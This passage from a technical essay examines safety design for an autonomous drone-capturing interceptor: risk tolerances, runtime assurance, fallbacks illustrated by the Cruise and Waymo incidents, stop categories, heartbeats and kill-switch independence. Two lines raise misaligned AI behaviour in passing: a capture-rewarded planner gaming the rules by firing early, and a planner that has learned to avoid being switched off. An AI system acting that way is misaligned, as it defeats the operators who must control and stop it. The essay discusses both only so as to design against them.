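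To correct this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collected 1,000 new walks after each change of plan and enlarged the radius by the maximum amount the next change could shift the pedestrian's path. The tube then met its target. However, the proof requires a known limit on how strongly people respond to the robot. Simulation designers can calculate this limit, but an airfield would have to estimate it from how real mechanics behave.

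Another approach is to adjust the margin continuously while the robot moves. The robot of Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, predicts pedestrians' positions 12 steps ahead. It enlarges its margins when recent predictions were too often wrong and shrinks them when they were right. A planner proposes a path, and a separate check accepts it only if it stays clear of everyone by the current margin. Otherwise the robot tries slower or braking manoeuvres. The guarantee is

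*share of steps too close to a person ≤ δ + r + share with an untracked person + share with no certified action*

where *δ* is the target error rate and *r* shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it covers only the long-run share of steps with errors. Larger margins later in the run can therefore offset an early error in the average, even if the robot hit someone. The last two terms also have no upper limit, so the formula gives little protection if the robot often overlooks people. In simulations by Guo and colleagues with crowds of up to 12 people, the robot reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of trials and collided in at most 10 per cent. They ran only ten trials per setting, so 10 per cent represents a single trial with a collision.

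### Why permitted engagements can be riskier than they look

Suppose 10 per cent of the situations at the airfield are dangerous and carry a 1 per cent risk of injury, perhaps because someone is working in the dark. The other 90 per cent carry a risk of 0.005 per cent. The estimator classifies 95 per cent of the dangerous situations correctly and the rest as safe. The interceptor fires whenever the estimated risk is below the tolerance of 0.01 per cent, so every capture it makes appears to carry a risk of only 0.005 per cent.

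Out of 100,000 situations, it permits 90,000 safe captures and 500 dangerous ones. The average risk is

*(90,000 × 0.00005 + 500 × 0.01) / 90,500 ≈ 0.000105*

or 0.0105 per cent, which is above the tolerance. The 500 mistaken captures are about half a per cent of the total but account for more than half of the expected injuries. If the airfield became busier and 20 per cent of situations were dangerous, the average would rise to about 0.017 per cent with exactly the same estimator. A tolerance therefore cannot be a property of the robot alone.

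The problem gets worse when the planner can choose among several routes. Suppose ten approach routes each carry a true risk of 2 in 10,000, and each estimate has an independent 10 per cent chance of being low enough to pass. An interceptor that considers only one route will fire wrongly in 10 per cent of such cases. If it estimates all ten and takes the one that looks safest, it will fire wrongly in 65 per cent, because at least one estimate is likely to be low enough to pass. Conformal prediction does not solve this problem. The robot in *SentryVLA* samples several candidate actions and selects one by its reliability score, but the paper limits its guarantee to a single sampled candidate, before selection.

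The airfield should therefore compare predictions with results among the captures the interceptor chose, not among all the situations it met. Injuries are too rare for this comparison, but near misses are more frequent. If the software predicts that a drone will land within five metres of a person in 1 per cent of permitted captures, but this happens in 3 per cent, the engineers can find the error before anyone gets hurt.

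### Setting the trigger

A trigger that stops the robot more readily misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose the airfield makes its estimator stricter, so that it flags 99 per cent of dangerous situations but also 20 per cent of safe ones. If 10 per cent of situations are dangerous, the average risk of a permitted capture falls to about 0.0064 per cent, but the interceptor misses 180 safe captures in every 1,000 situations. Each intruder it leaves uncaptured may reach the runway, and an operator who sees mostly false alarms may be tempted to loosen the trigger.

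Designers rarely have enough recorded failures to measure how often a detector misses one. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) shows how to set a detection threshold for a two-armed robot from normal runs alone. The method scores each run by its most unusual moment and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs, *α*, would exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because a failure that looks normal will not exceed the threshold. The paper adds that worn parts, drifting sensors and changed surroundings make even the limit on false alarms less reliable.

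Counting false alarms per run instead of per check matters because the robot checks so often. If each check has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the interceptor makes ten checks a second, 18 per cent of 20-second approaches will end in a false alarm.

A trigger can also respond to the worst case within the margin of error, as in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which combines conformal prediction with temporal logic. If the interceptor expects to stay 4 metres inside the fence but its conformal margin of error is 6 metres, the worst case is 2 metres outside, which counts as −2 and triggers an override. The method widens the margin further to allow for conditions that differ moderately from those in the recordings, but the designer has to state in advance how large the difference may be.

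Stopping and resuming need separate thresholds. If the interceptor broke off above 1 in 10,000 and resumed just below it, a risk estimate wavering between 0.9 and 1.1 in 10,000 could make it switch back and forth several times a second. The operator might instead require it to break off above 1 in 10,000 and resume only after the estimate has stayed below 0.5 in 10,000 for five seconds. Chiu and colleagues' rover used the same thresholds in both directions, but it followed each response for some time before recalculating its score, which also slows switching.

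The operator should also limit how many times the robot may resume. If the estimator misses a danger 5 per cent of the time and the interceptor makes up to ten independent attempts at the same dangerous capture, it will fire in about 40 per cent of such cases. The fallback covers what the robot does between breaking off and resuming.

### How much testing a tolerance needs

If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

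*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

To show that the risk of injury is below 1 in 10,000, the airfield would need about 30,000 captures without an injury. At three captures a night, this would take 27 years. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 47,000 captures. Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, so even where the robot never collided, the true collision rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

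The trials must also resemble the robot's real use. Captures over an empty desert provide no evidence about mechanics, and a software update that changes the estimator can make earlier trials irrelevant. Simulation can supply 30,000 runs quickly, but those runs put an upper bound only on the simulator's failure rate.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing each step towards an injury separately. Suppose a person gets hurt only if the camera and then a heat sensor both miss him. About 300 trials without a failure would limit each sensor's failure rate to 1 per cent. The two sets of trials, 600 in total, would limit the chance of both failing to 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise take 30,000 trials. Engineers must test the heat sensor on cases that the camera misses, because fog may blind both. The confidence in the combined figure is also lower, at about 90 per cent.

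Lin and colleagues describe a first-generation problem, in which people may learn how dangerous a robot is only from the first deaths it causes. They argue that robots must be tested extensively in places without people, in increasingly difficult stages, before any civilian comes near them. They would allow deployment once a robot's mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's. Such tests can show where a netted drone falls and whether the sensors detect a dummy, but not how frightened mechanics behave, so some of the risk remains unmeasured when the first real shift begins.

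### Who may accept risk for bystanders

The operator chooses the figure of 1 in 10,000, but other people bear the risk. Lin and colleagues ask whether those people have agreed to it, know about it, and are especially vulnerable or innocent. Even soldiers may have little choice about the risk. In 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa and killed nine friendly soldiers.

Lin and colleagues conclude that civilians' consent is not required in war, because the laws of war demand only that armed forces try to minimise harm to them. They add that robots should endanger civilians no more than human soldiers do. A peacetime airfield cannot rely on this argument. It can get its mechanics' consent by telling them about the interceptor and letting them refuse to work under it, but it can't get the consent of everyone who drives along the road outside.

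Lin and colleagues also compare three standards for deciding when a risk is unacceptable: each individual's own judgement, the view of a fair and informed member of the community, and evidence or expert testimony. They reject individual judgement because bystanders do not choose the risk and people's aversion to risk varies erratically. They consider only the third standard plausible for military robots. But while evidence can establish that a risk is 1 in 10,000, deciding whether a mechanic should bear it to keep flights on time requires something closer to the community's view.

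A total also does not show how the risk is distributed. The 3 per cent from 300 captures amounts to 1 in 100,000 for each person if 3,000 people share it equally. If the same mechanic is the only person on the grass every night, he bears almost all of it. An operator can prevent this by also limiting the yearly risk to any one person, which would require the software to keep a separate count for each regular worker.

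Majumdar and Pavone imagine a public agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the harm their robots might do. The deposit would pay for compensation, but the agency would still have to decide which risks money can't justify. The airfield's operator is poorly placed to decide that alone, because it benefits from an open runway while other people suffer the injuries.

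## Falling back when the tolerance is exceeded

When the estimated chance of injury rises above 1 in 10,000, the airfield's interceptor falls back by breaking off and flying to its holding area. A fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition the robot can reach and remain in with acceptable risk. A wheeled robot can stand still for days, but a drone can hover only while its battery lasts. If the interceptor has eight minutes of charge left and needs two to land, the holding area is a safe state for six minutes, after which the interceptor needs another fallback.

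Every option depends on conditions that may not hold when the robot needs it.

| Fallback | What the interceptor does | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Break off | Stops approaching and keeps the net in the launcher | Nothing irreversible has begun, and leaving the intruder alone is safer |
| Hold | Hovers where it is | The battery lasts, the position estimate is good and the ground below is empty |
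| Retreat | Flies to the holding area | The route is clear and the interceptor can find it |
| Reduce speed or force | Closes in more slowly, or follows with a light instead of a net | The controller works, and the danger comes from speed or force |
| Ask the operator | Sends a request and waits | The link works, somebody is free to answer, and waiting is safe |

The right fallback therefore depends on what triggered it. The interceptor can still retreat by satellite navigation if a camera has failed, but the same retreat may take it over the road if the satellite receiver has failed.

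### Runtime assurance

A governor can block the launcher indefinitely, but a drone in flight always needs motor commands. Runtime assurance provides them by using a simple, checked monitor to watch a complex controller and switch to a simple, checked fallback controller when necessary.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module with a switch. The paper's example of a safety controller comes from Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling and pulling up in a predefined manoeuvre.

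In each cycle, the monitor takes the command that the complex controller wants to send and predicts the robot's next state. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in simpler notation is

*command = planner's command, if the predicted next state is in S; fallback command otherwise*

For this to work, *S* may contain only states from which the fallback controller can reach a safe state without breaking a limit. A monitor that waits for the robot to break a limit will always switch too late. For example, an interceptor one metre inside the fence and flying towards it at 20 metres per second is still within its operating limits, but it is not in *S* because nothing can stop it in time.

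Designers can work out *S* in advance and store it as a formula, or the software can simulate the fallback from the predicted state in every cycle. If the simulated flight ends safely, the software stores it and lets the planner continue. If not, the robot follows the last safe flight stored. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* notes that this approach needs no prior proof that the fallback controller is safe. The approach does need an accurate simulation of the robot and enough computing power to run it several times a second.

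The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft in general. It lets a manufacturer use a function too complex to certify by the usual methods if a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft within safe bounds. The manufacturer must show that these parts are trustworthy. The airfield could then replace its planner with a learned one without proving anything about how the new planner makes decisions.

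However, the monitor and the planner often share sensors, so false satellite signals can cause errors in both at once. The fallback controller also needs the same motors and battery as the planner, so the architecture protects against bad decisions much better than against broken parts.

### How early the monitor has to switch

The braking formula for the geofence also sets the monitor's trigger distance. An interceptor flying straight towards the fence at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, 10 for the delay and 40 for the braking. With a position error of up to 10 metres, the monitor has to switch 60 metres from the fence. If it switched at 30 metres, the interceptor would travel 10 metres before it began to brake, cross the fence at about 14 metres per second and stop 20 metres outside, or 30 metres outside with the worst position error. With the same allowance for error, a trigger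 at 30 metres is early enough only at speeds below about 12 metres per second.

The distance also depends on which fallback the robot uses. If the interceptor turns away instead of braking, with the same sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its turning circle has a radius of

*20² / 5 = 80 metres*

Adding the delay and the position error gives 100 metres. If an engineer changed the fallback from braking to turning but left the trigger at 60 metres, the interceptor would cross the fence.

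If a strong tailwind reduced braking to 4 metres per second squared, the interceptor would need 70 metres to stop instead of 60. Designers therefore have to assume the weakest braking they expect, so the interceptor has to turn back earlier than necessary on most nights.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves the planner alone until the last safe moment and then takes all control away. A control barrier function restricts the planner gradually. Designers choose a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive while the robot has some safety margin and zero at the edge. The robot must then satisfy

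*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink. When none remains, it may not shrink at all.

For the interceptor, a suitable margin is the distance to the fence minus the distance needed to brake:

*h = d − v² / 2a*

At 20 metres per second, the braking distance is 40 metres. If *α* is 0.5 per second, the inequality permits the following:

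| Distance to the fence | Margin *h* | What the interceptor may do at 20 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 60 metres | Speed up by at most 2.5 metres per second squared |
| 80 metres | 40 metres | Keep its speed |
| 60 metres | 20 metres | Brake by at least 2.5 metres per second squared |
| 40 metres | 0 metres | Brake as hard as it can |

These figures leave out the response delay and the position error, which the designer would also subtract from the margin. In each cycle, a filter passes on the permitted command closest to the planner's command. The robot can therefore continue a chase along the fence while the filter limits only its movement towards the fence.

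A badly chosen *h* can require more than the robot is able to do. If the designer had used only the distance to the fence, the inequality would have allowed 20 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres. To keep satisfying it, the interceptor would have had to brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice what its motors can do. The guarantee holds only if some permitted command exists in every state the robot can reach, and designers have to prove this for each robot. The proof takes a few lines for a drone and a straight fence. For a drone above walking people, the designer also needs a limit on how fast the people move, and no inequality protects a person the sensors miss.

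### Minimal risk conditions

Runtime assurance assumes a known safe state, but designers of driverless cars have found that state difficult to define. They call it a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this name overstates the requirement, since the remaining risk need not be minimal. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

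The risk of stopping depends on the place. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, particularly on a highway. Stopping in a lane is usually unsafe on a motorway, where other vehicles arrive at high speed, and less dangerous on slower roads. Trying to reach a better place can also increase the risk, for instance if a fault makes the car swerve into the left lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which concerns remotely driven vehicles, argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre even if it ends in a stable stop, since any other manoeuvre may end that way too.

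The driverless-taxi company Cruise chose a car's fallback according to how serious the fault was, according to an investigation report it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. If a safety system had a tolerable fault, the car completed its trip under stricter limits and went back for repair. If the fault was more serious, the car pulled over. If the car lost part of its main driving function, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and if it lost all of that function, it stopped quickly in its lane.

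This ladder sensibly matches the fallback to what the car can still do, but not to the car's surroundings. In San Francisco, one car with working hardware moved when it should have stayed where it was, and two years later many others wrongly stayed put.

### A car that moved: Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had just begun to brake when it hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour. It ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

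A post-collision rule had made the car pull over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and remaining stationary based on who was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

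Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the system wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. According to Exponent, both errors contributed to the movement. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision.

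The car stopped when it did because of a much simpler check, which had no information about pedestrians. It detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check limited the harm but could not prevent it, because it reacted about four seconds after the car had started to move, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

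Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The recall describes the defect narrowly, as a wrong response that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Koopman recommends a broader rule, that a car should locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. After a collision, it should also wait briefly for remote staff, even if it blocks the road. The broader rule is better because a designer cannot list every way a person may end up under a car, but it will leave more cars standing in traffic. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier blockages may have led to a design in which the car moved so soon after a collision.

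### Cars that waited: Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, told the state's regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer.

This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park its cars or recall them to the depot.

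829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, totalling at least 53 hours. The company says that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also said that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

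The average hides some serious disruptions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension evidently did not clear the streets, because cars without passengers still had to get through the same intersections.

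This could happen without any car breaking down. Each car followed a cautious rule without knowing that the whole district had lost power, that hundreds of other cars might send similar requests, or how long the answer would take. Fortune (2025) reported Koopman's view that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. That distinction is not clear-cut, since the software contained the instruction to wait. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Waymo had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to its current scale.

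Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Inside such a region, cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This removes many of the requests, but one wrong entry could give every car in the region incorrect information at once. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors were not convinced that the promised changes were sufficient, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

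The outage was unusual only in its scale. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) analysed publicly documented incidents and found that stopped driverless cars had obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency services and created accessibility problems for passengers and pedestrians. A fallback that reduces the risk of a crash can therefore increase the risk to someone waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

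### Handing over to a person

Unlike the other fallbacks, asking the operator takes an unpredictable amount of time. The operator has to notice the request, understand the situation and decide, and the answer has to reach the robot. An interceptor that kept flying in the meantime could leave the airfield before the answer came. The robot can therefore ask only after an automatic fallback, or well before the danger.

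The relief-convoy system of Bush and Wang makes its request early, about a particular part of the planned mission. The operator can override that part alone or take full manual control of a vehicle. An airfield operator who learned a minute beforehand that a chase might lead towards the workshop could judge that stretch without having to fly the interceptor.

Remote staff can be connected to a robot and still not understand what has happened. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, when it was already pulling over. Koopman's timeline shows that, although they had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet, Cruise still classified the event as a minor collision after 20 minutes and raised it to the most serious level only after two hours. A 14-second video, which arrived after three minutes, showed the collision but not the dragging. The company's crisis team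 received the first unambiguous message about the dragging more than six hours after the crash. An operator who must decide within seconds needs the robot to send a record of what happened just before the request as well as a live picture.

Requests also tend to arrive together. Suppose a company has ten remote operators and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour it contains 150 requests, and a new one will wait seven and a half minutes. The wait keeps growing for as long as requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them.

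Companies cannot plan for this using the average number of requests, because a power cut or a storm triggers requests from many robots at once. The same event can affect the people who are supposed to help. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. that day because its own facilities had lost power. Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in autonomous vehicles, told Insurance Journal that operators should face additional permit requirements as their fleets grow. SFMTA asked the regulator to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and exercises to test them.

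People on the scene are a poor substitute for missing remote staff. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo and city officials agreed that they had relied too much on first responders to move stopped cars. When firefighters arrived at the burning substation that had caused the outage, they first had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

The operator therefore has to specify how long the robot waits for an answer and what it does in the meantime. The airfield could have the interceptor hover for ten seconds after sending a request, then fly to the holding area if nobody has answered. Silence must never count as permission to fire. The right default for movement is less obvious, because a car that stays put until someone answers may block a fire engine for an hour. It needs a further option after a set time, such as moving slowly to the kerb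 once it has established that nobody is in front of it or underneath.

If several interceptors may send requests at the same time, the airfield should also limit how many can fly per operator. With four interceptors and 20 seconds per decision, the last one waits 80 seconds for its answer. It needs enough battery for that wait and the flight home.

### When it is safer to finish

Breaking off is safe as long as the net is in the launcher. Suppose the airfield buys a different net, which stays attached to the interceptor by a line so that it can carry the catch to the holding area. On the way there, a mechanic walks out onto the grass below. The interceptor has three courses, with fictional figures:

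| Course | Chance of injuring the mechanic |
|---|---|
| Release the line at once | 200 in 10,000 |
| Hover until he leaves, with the motors under strain | 20 in 10,000 |
| Carry on to the holding area | 5 in 10,000 |

All three courses exceed the tolerance of 1 in 10,000. A rule that ends the engagement when the risk is too high would make the interceptor drop the drone it has caught, which is the most dangerous of the three. The American requirement to terminate an engagement or seek operator input has the same problem, because dropping the drone counts as terminating the engagement. Seeking input is no better here if the interceptor has to hover above the mechanic while it waits.

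When the risk exceeds the tolerance, the robot should therefore choose the least risky option it still has, even if that option would have been unacceptable at the start. In this case, it should finish the carry.

The interceptor also has to consider this possibility before it fires. Suppose the capture itself carries a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will walk under the route during the carry. If the fallback is to release the line, the total risk is

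*0.5 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.5 in 10,000*

and the interceptor may not fire. If the fallback is to carry on, the total is

*0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.6 in 10,000*

and it may. The choice of fallback thus decides whether the engagement is permissible in the first place, just as the choice between braking and turning decides how close the interceptor may fly to the fence.

A planner rewarded for captures could exploit the permission to finish by hurrying to fire before a rising risk estimate reached the tolerance, because it would not have to release the intruder once the tolerance was exceeded. The operator can limit this by starting the permission only when the net has closed around the intruder and by restricting it to the carry. The permission doesn't cover a chase, because the interceptor can abandon a chase without dropping anything.

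The other limits need the same distinction. If the clock passes 05:00 during a carry, the interceptor must not fire again, but it should keep holding the drone. The switch that disarms the launcher must also leave the line clamped, because the radio link can fail during a carry.

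## Conditions for deactivation

The airfield's interceptor must disarm and land when the operator commands it, when the radio link has been silent for 30 seconds, or when its position error exceeds 10 metres. Other ways of disabling a robot vary in how easily people can reverse them.

| Action | What happens to the interceptor | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Aborting an engagement | It breaks off its approach but stays armed | The interceptor itself, if the rule permits another attempt |
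| Disarming | A switch cuts power to the net launcher | An authorised person |
| Powering down | Motors and computers stop after landing | A person at the landing site |
| Self-neutralising | A surge burns out the launcher's firing circuit | A workshop, by replacing the circuit |
| Self-destructing | A charge destroys the interceptor | Nobody |

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which covers landmines, defines three permanent measures. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, and a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation means that a component the munition needs, such as its battery, runs out irreversibly. Unlike a mine's self-deactivation, the interceptor's deactivation lasts only until a person restores the interceptor.

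Permanent measures make sense when an enemy might capture the robot or nobody can retrieve it. At an airfield they mostly add danger. A false alarm that disarms the interceptor causes a delay of a few minutes, but one that makes it self-destruct scatters fragments over the grass. Self-destruction can therefore count as an engagement, so the risk tolerance should apply to it.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

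Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* lists three categories of stop for industrial machines. Category 0 cuts power to the actuators immediately, so the machine stops without control. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* treats an emergency stop as a category 1 stop. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the 2006 edition of the international standard on emergency stops allowed either category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable for deactivation because the machine can start again at once. The robot manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a category 2 stop that lets a robot resume automatically once no worker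 is in its space.

A category 0 stop is safe only if the machine is harmless without power. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, assume that this condition holds for their example circuits but note that it does not hold for every machine. A drone that loses power at a height of 45 metres hits the ground at about 30 metres per second.

A robot arm holding an engine block poses a similar danger. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that usually only the brake in the drive motor holds up a stationary vertical axis. Wear or oil can weaken this brake until the load drops. According to the guide, it is preferable to use a category 1 stop, in which the motor slows the load and the brake only has to hold it.

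The EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also requires that the machine not drop anything it is holding when the power or network connection fails.

The interceptor needs a different stop for each part. Category 0 suits the launcher, as long as the launcher needs power to fire. If an electromagnet held back a spring-loaded net, cutting the power would launch the net. The motors need category 1, so that the interceptor lands before they lose power. The clamp on the line that carries a caught drone should need power to open but not to stay shut.

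Even this kind of clamp can wear out. DGUV recommends an automatic brake test at least once a shift and a second, redundant safeguard wherever people have to work under the load. The airfield could test the clamp before each night's first flight and keep people away from the carrying route.

### How a stop reaches the robot

The simplest trigger is the operator's command. When the operator presses the button, the console sends a coded message and repeats it until the interceptor replies. The receiver checks that the message comes from the right console, then opens a switch to cut the launcher's power. The console should display "disarmed" only after a sensor confirms that the launcher circuit is dead, because the interceptor's reply shows only that the message arrived.

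The Machinery Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires remotely controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units. An interceptor that checks commands too strictly may reject a genuine but garbled order to disarm. Disarming by mistake does less harm than arming by mistake, so the designer can accept a short, robust code for disarming and require a longer one for arming.

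A heartbeat is a short message that the console sends at regular intervals, such as once a second. Each valid heartbeat restarts a countdown in the interceptor, which disarms and lands if the countdown reaches zero. The regulation requires a similar device on remotely controlled machines, which must stop if they detect no validation signal within a time chosen by the designer. Every heartbeat needs a fresh number or time stamp, because otherwise someone could keep the interceptor armed by replaying a recorded one.

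A heartbeat confirms that the console is transmitting, but the operator may be asleep. Industrial robots address this problem with a switch that a worker holds in its middle position while programming the robot at close range. The robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches the hand. Nobody can hold a switch for seven hours, but the console could prompt the operator to press a button every ten minutes and stop the heartbeat if nobody does.

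A watchdog timer detects frozen software. It is a separate electronic counter that runs down to zero in, for example, a fifth of a second unless the main software resets it. When the software freezes, the counter reaches zero, cuts power to the launcher and switches the motors to the fallback controller. The software should reset the counter only after it has completed every stage of its loop, including the governor's checks. If a minor routine resets it automatically, the counter won't reach zero when the planner freezes. A watchdog can't detect wrong decisions if the software still resets the counter on time.

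Authorisation can also expire automatically. The interceptor's permission already ends at 05:00 on its mission clock, but the operator could instead issue 20-minute permits and renew them through the night. If the operator's console failed or the operator was called away, the permit would then expire within 20 minutes.

Tamper detection covers changes to the robot itself. A switch can detect that someone has opened the casing, and the software can calculate a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program or its settings. OSHA suggests comparing the checksums of a robot's safety settings to see quickly whether they have changed since the last inspection. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not, but doesn't require them to stop because of it. A weapon should also stay disarmed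 until a person has explained the change.

The last resort is independent flight termination, a separate system with its own receiver and battery that works even if everything else has failed. It ends the flight by stopping the motors and may release a parachute. This is a category 0 stop in the air, so it is justified only when letting the drone fly on would be more dangerous than bringing it down.

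A parachute softens the landing but makes its location less certain. An interceptor descending from 45 metres at 5 metres per second takes nine seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 72 metres in that time. If this happens near the fence, the interceptor could land on the road.

### Keeping the cut-off separate

Designers could save weight by sending every stop command through the main computer, which would then open the launcher's switch. But the command would fail if the computer had frozen, and a programming error or an intruder's code could block it.

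A stop button that depends on the robot's main computer can fail often even if the computer is highly reliable, because the operator is most likely to need the button when the computer isn't responding. Suppose the computer works 99.9 per cent of the time and the operator presses the button ten times a year. If four of those presses are because the computer has frozen, the button will fail four times out of ten.

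Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have an independent emergency stop as well as a protective stop. OSHA's manual defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion independently of both the control program and the application programs. For the interceptor, this means wiring a second receiver directly to a switch in the launcher's power supply and giving the main computer no connection that would let it close the switch again. This separation also limits what a planner could do if it had learned to avoid being switched off.

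Two circuits can still share a battery or an antenna. If a shared battery fails, the launcher loses power and cannot fire. A shared antenna matters more, because one broken cable would block both the ordinary and emergency commands. The heartbeat covers this case, because the broken cable blocks it too and the countdown runs out.

### When the link goes silent

A robot can be designed to deactivate when it stops receiving a heartbeat, a regular signal from its operator. Anyone with a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out the radio link, can then disable it. But if the robot keeps operating without the signal, it acts without supervision, and a jammer can prevent the operator from stopping it.

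The length of the timeout determines how much of each risk the airfield accepts. The comparison below uses the interceptor's speed of 25 metres per second. Only the figures for ordinary radio fading are new, and they are fictional.

| | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivations caused by ordinary fading | 10 a night | 1 in 20 nights | 1 a year |
| Jamming needed to disable the interceptor | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
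| Distance it can fly out of contact | 50 metres | 750 metres | 7.5 kilometres |
| Captures it can complete out of contact | Usually none | 1 | 3 |

A capture takes 15 seconds, and each new intruder must first get a warning and 20 seconds to leave. With a timeout of 30 seconds, the interceptor can complete a capture it was about to begin when the link failed, but has no time for another. With a timeout of five minutes, it could use up all three of its permitted engagements. A timeout of 2 seconds prevents almost all unsupervised captures, but someone would have to walk out and restore the interceptor ten times a night.

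The airfield could use two timeouts. After 2 seconds without contact, the interceptor would hold its fire, then resume by itself when the link returns. After 30 seconds, it would disarm and land, and only a person could restore it. Ordinary fading would then cause brief pauses, and the interceptor would never fire its net after more than 2 seconds without contact.

A jammer could still transmit in short bursts, which would stop captures without triggering the 30-second limit. The software can add up the silent periods and deactivate the interceptor when they exceed, for example, one minute in any ten. The operator then knows that the interceptor is no longer useful and that flights may have to stop, but the runway remains unprotected.

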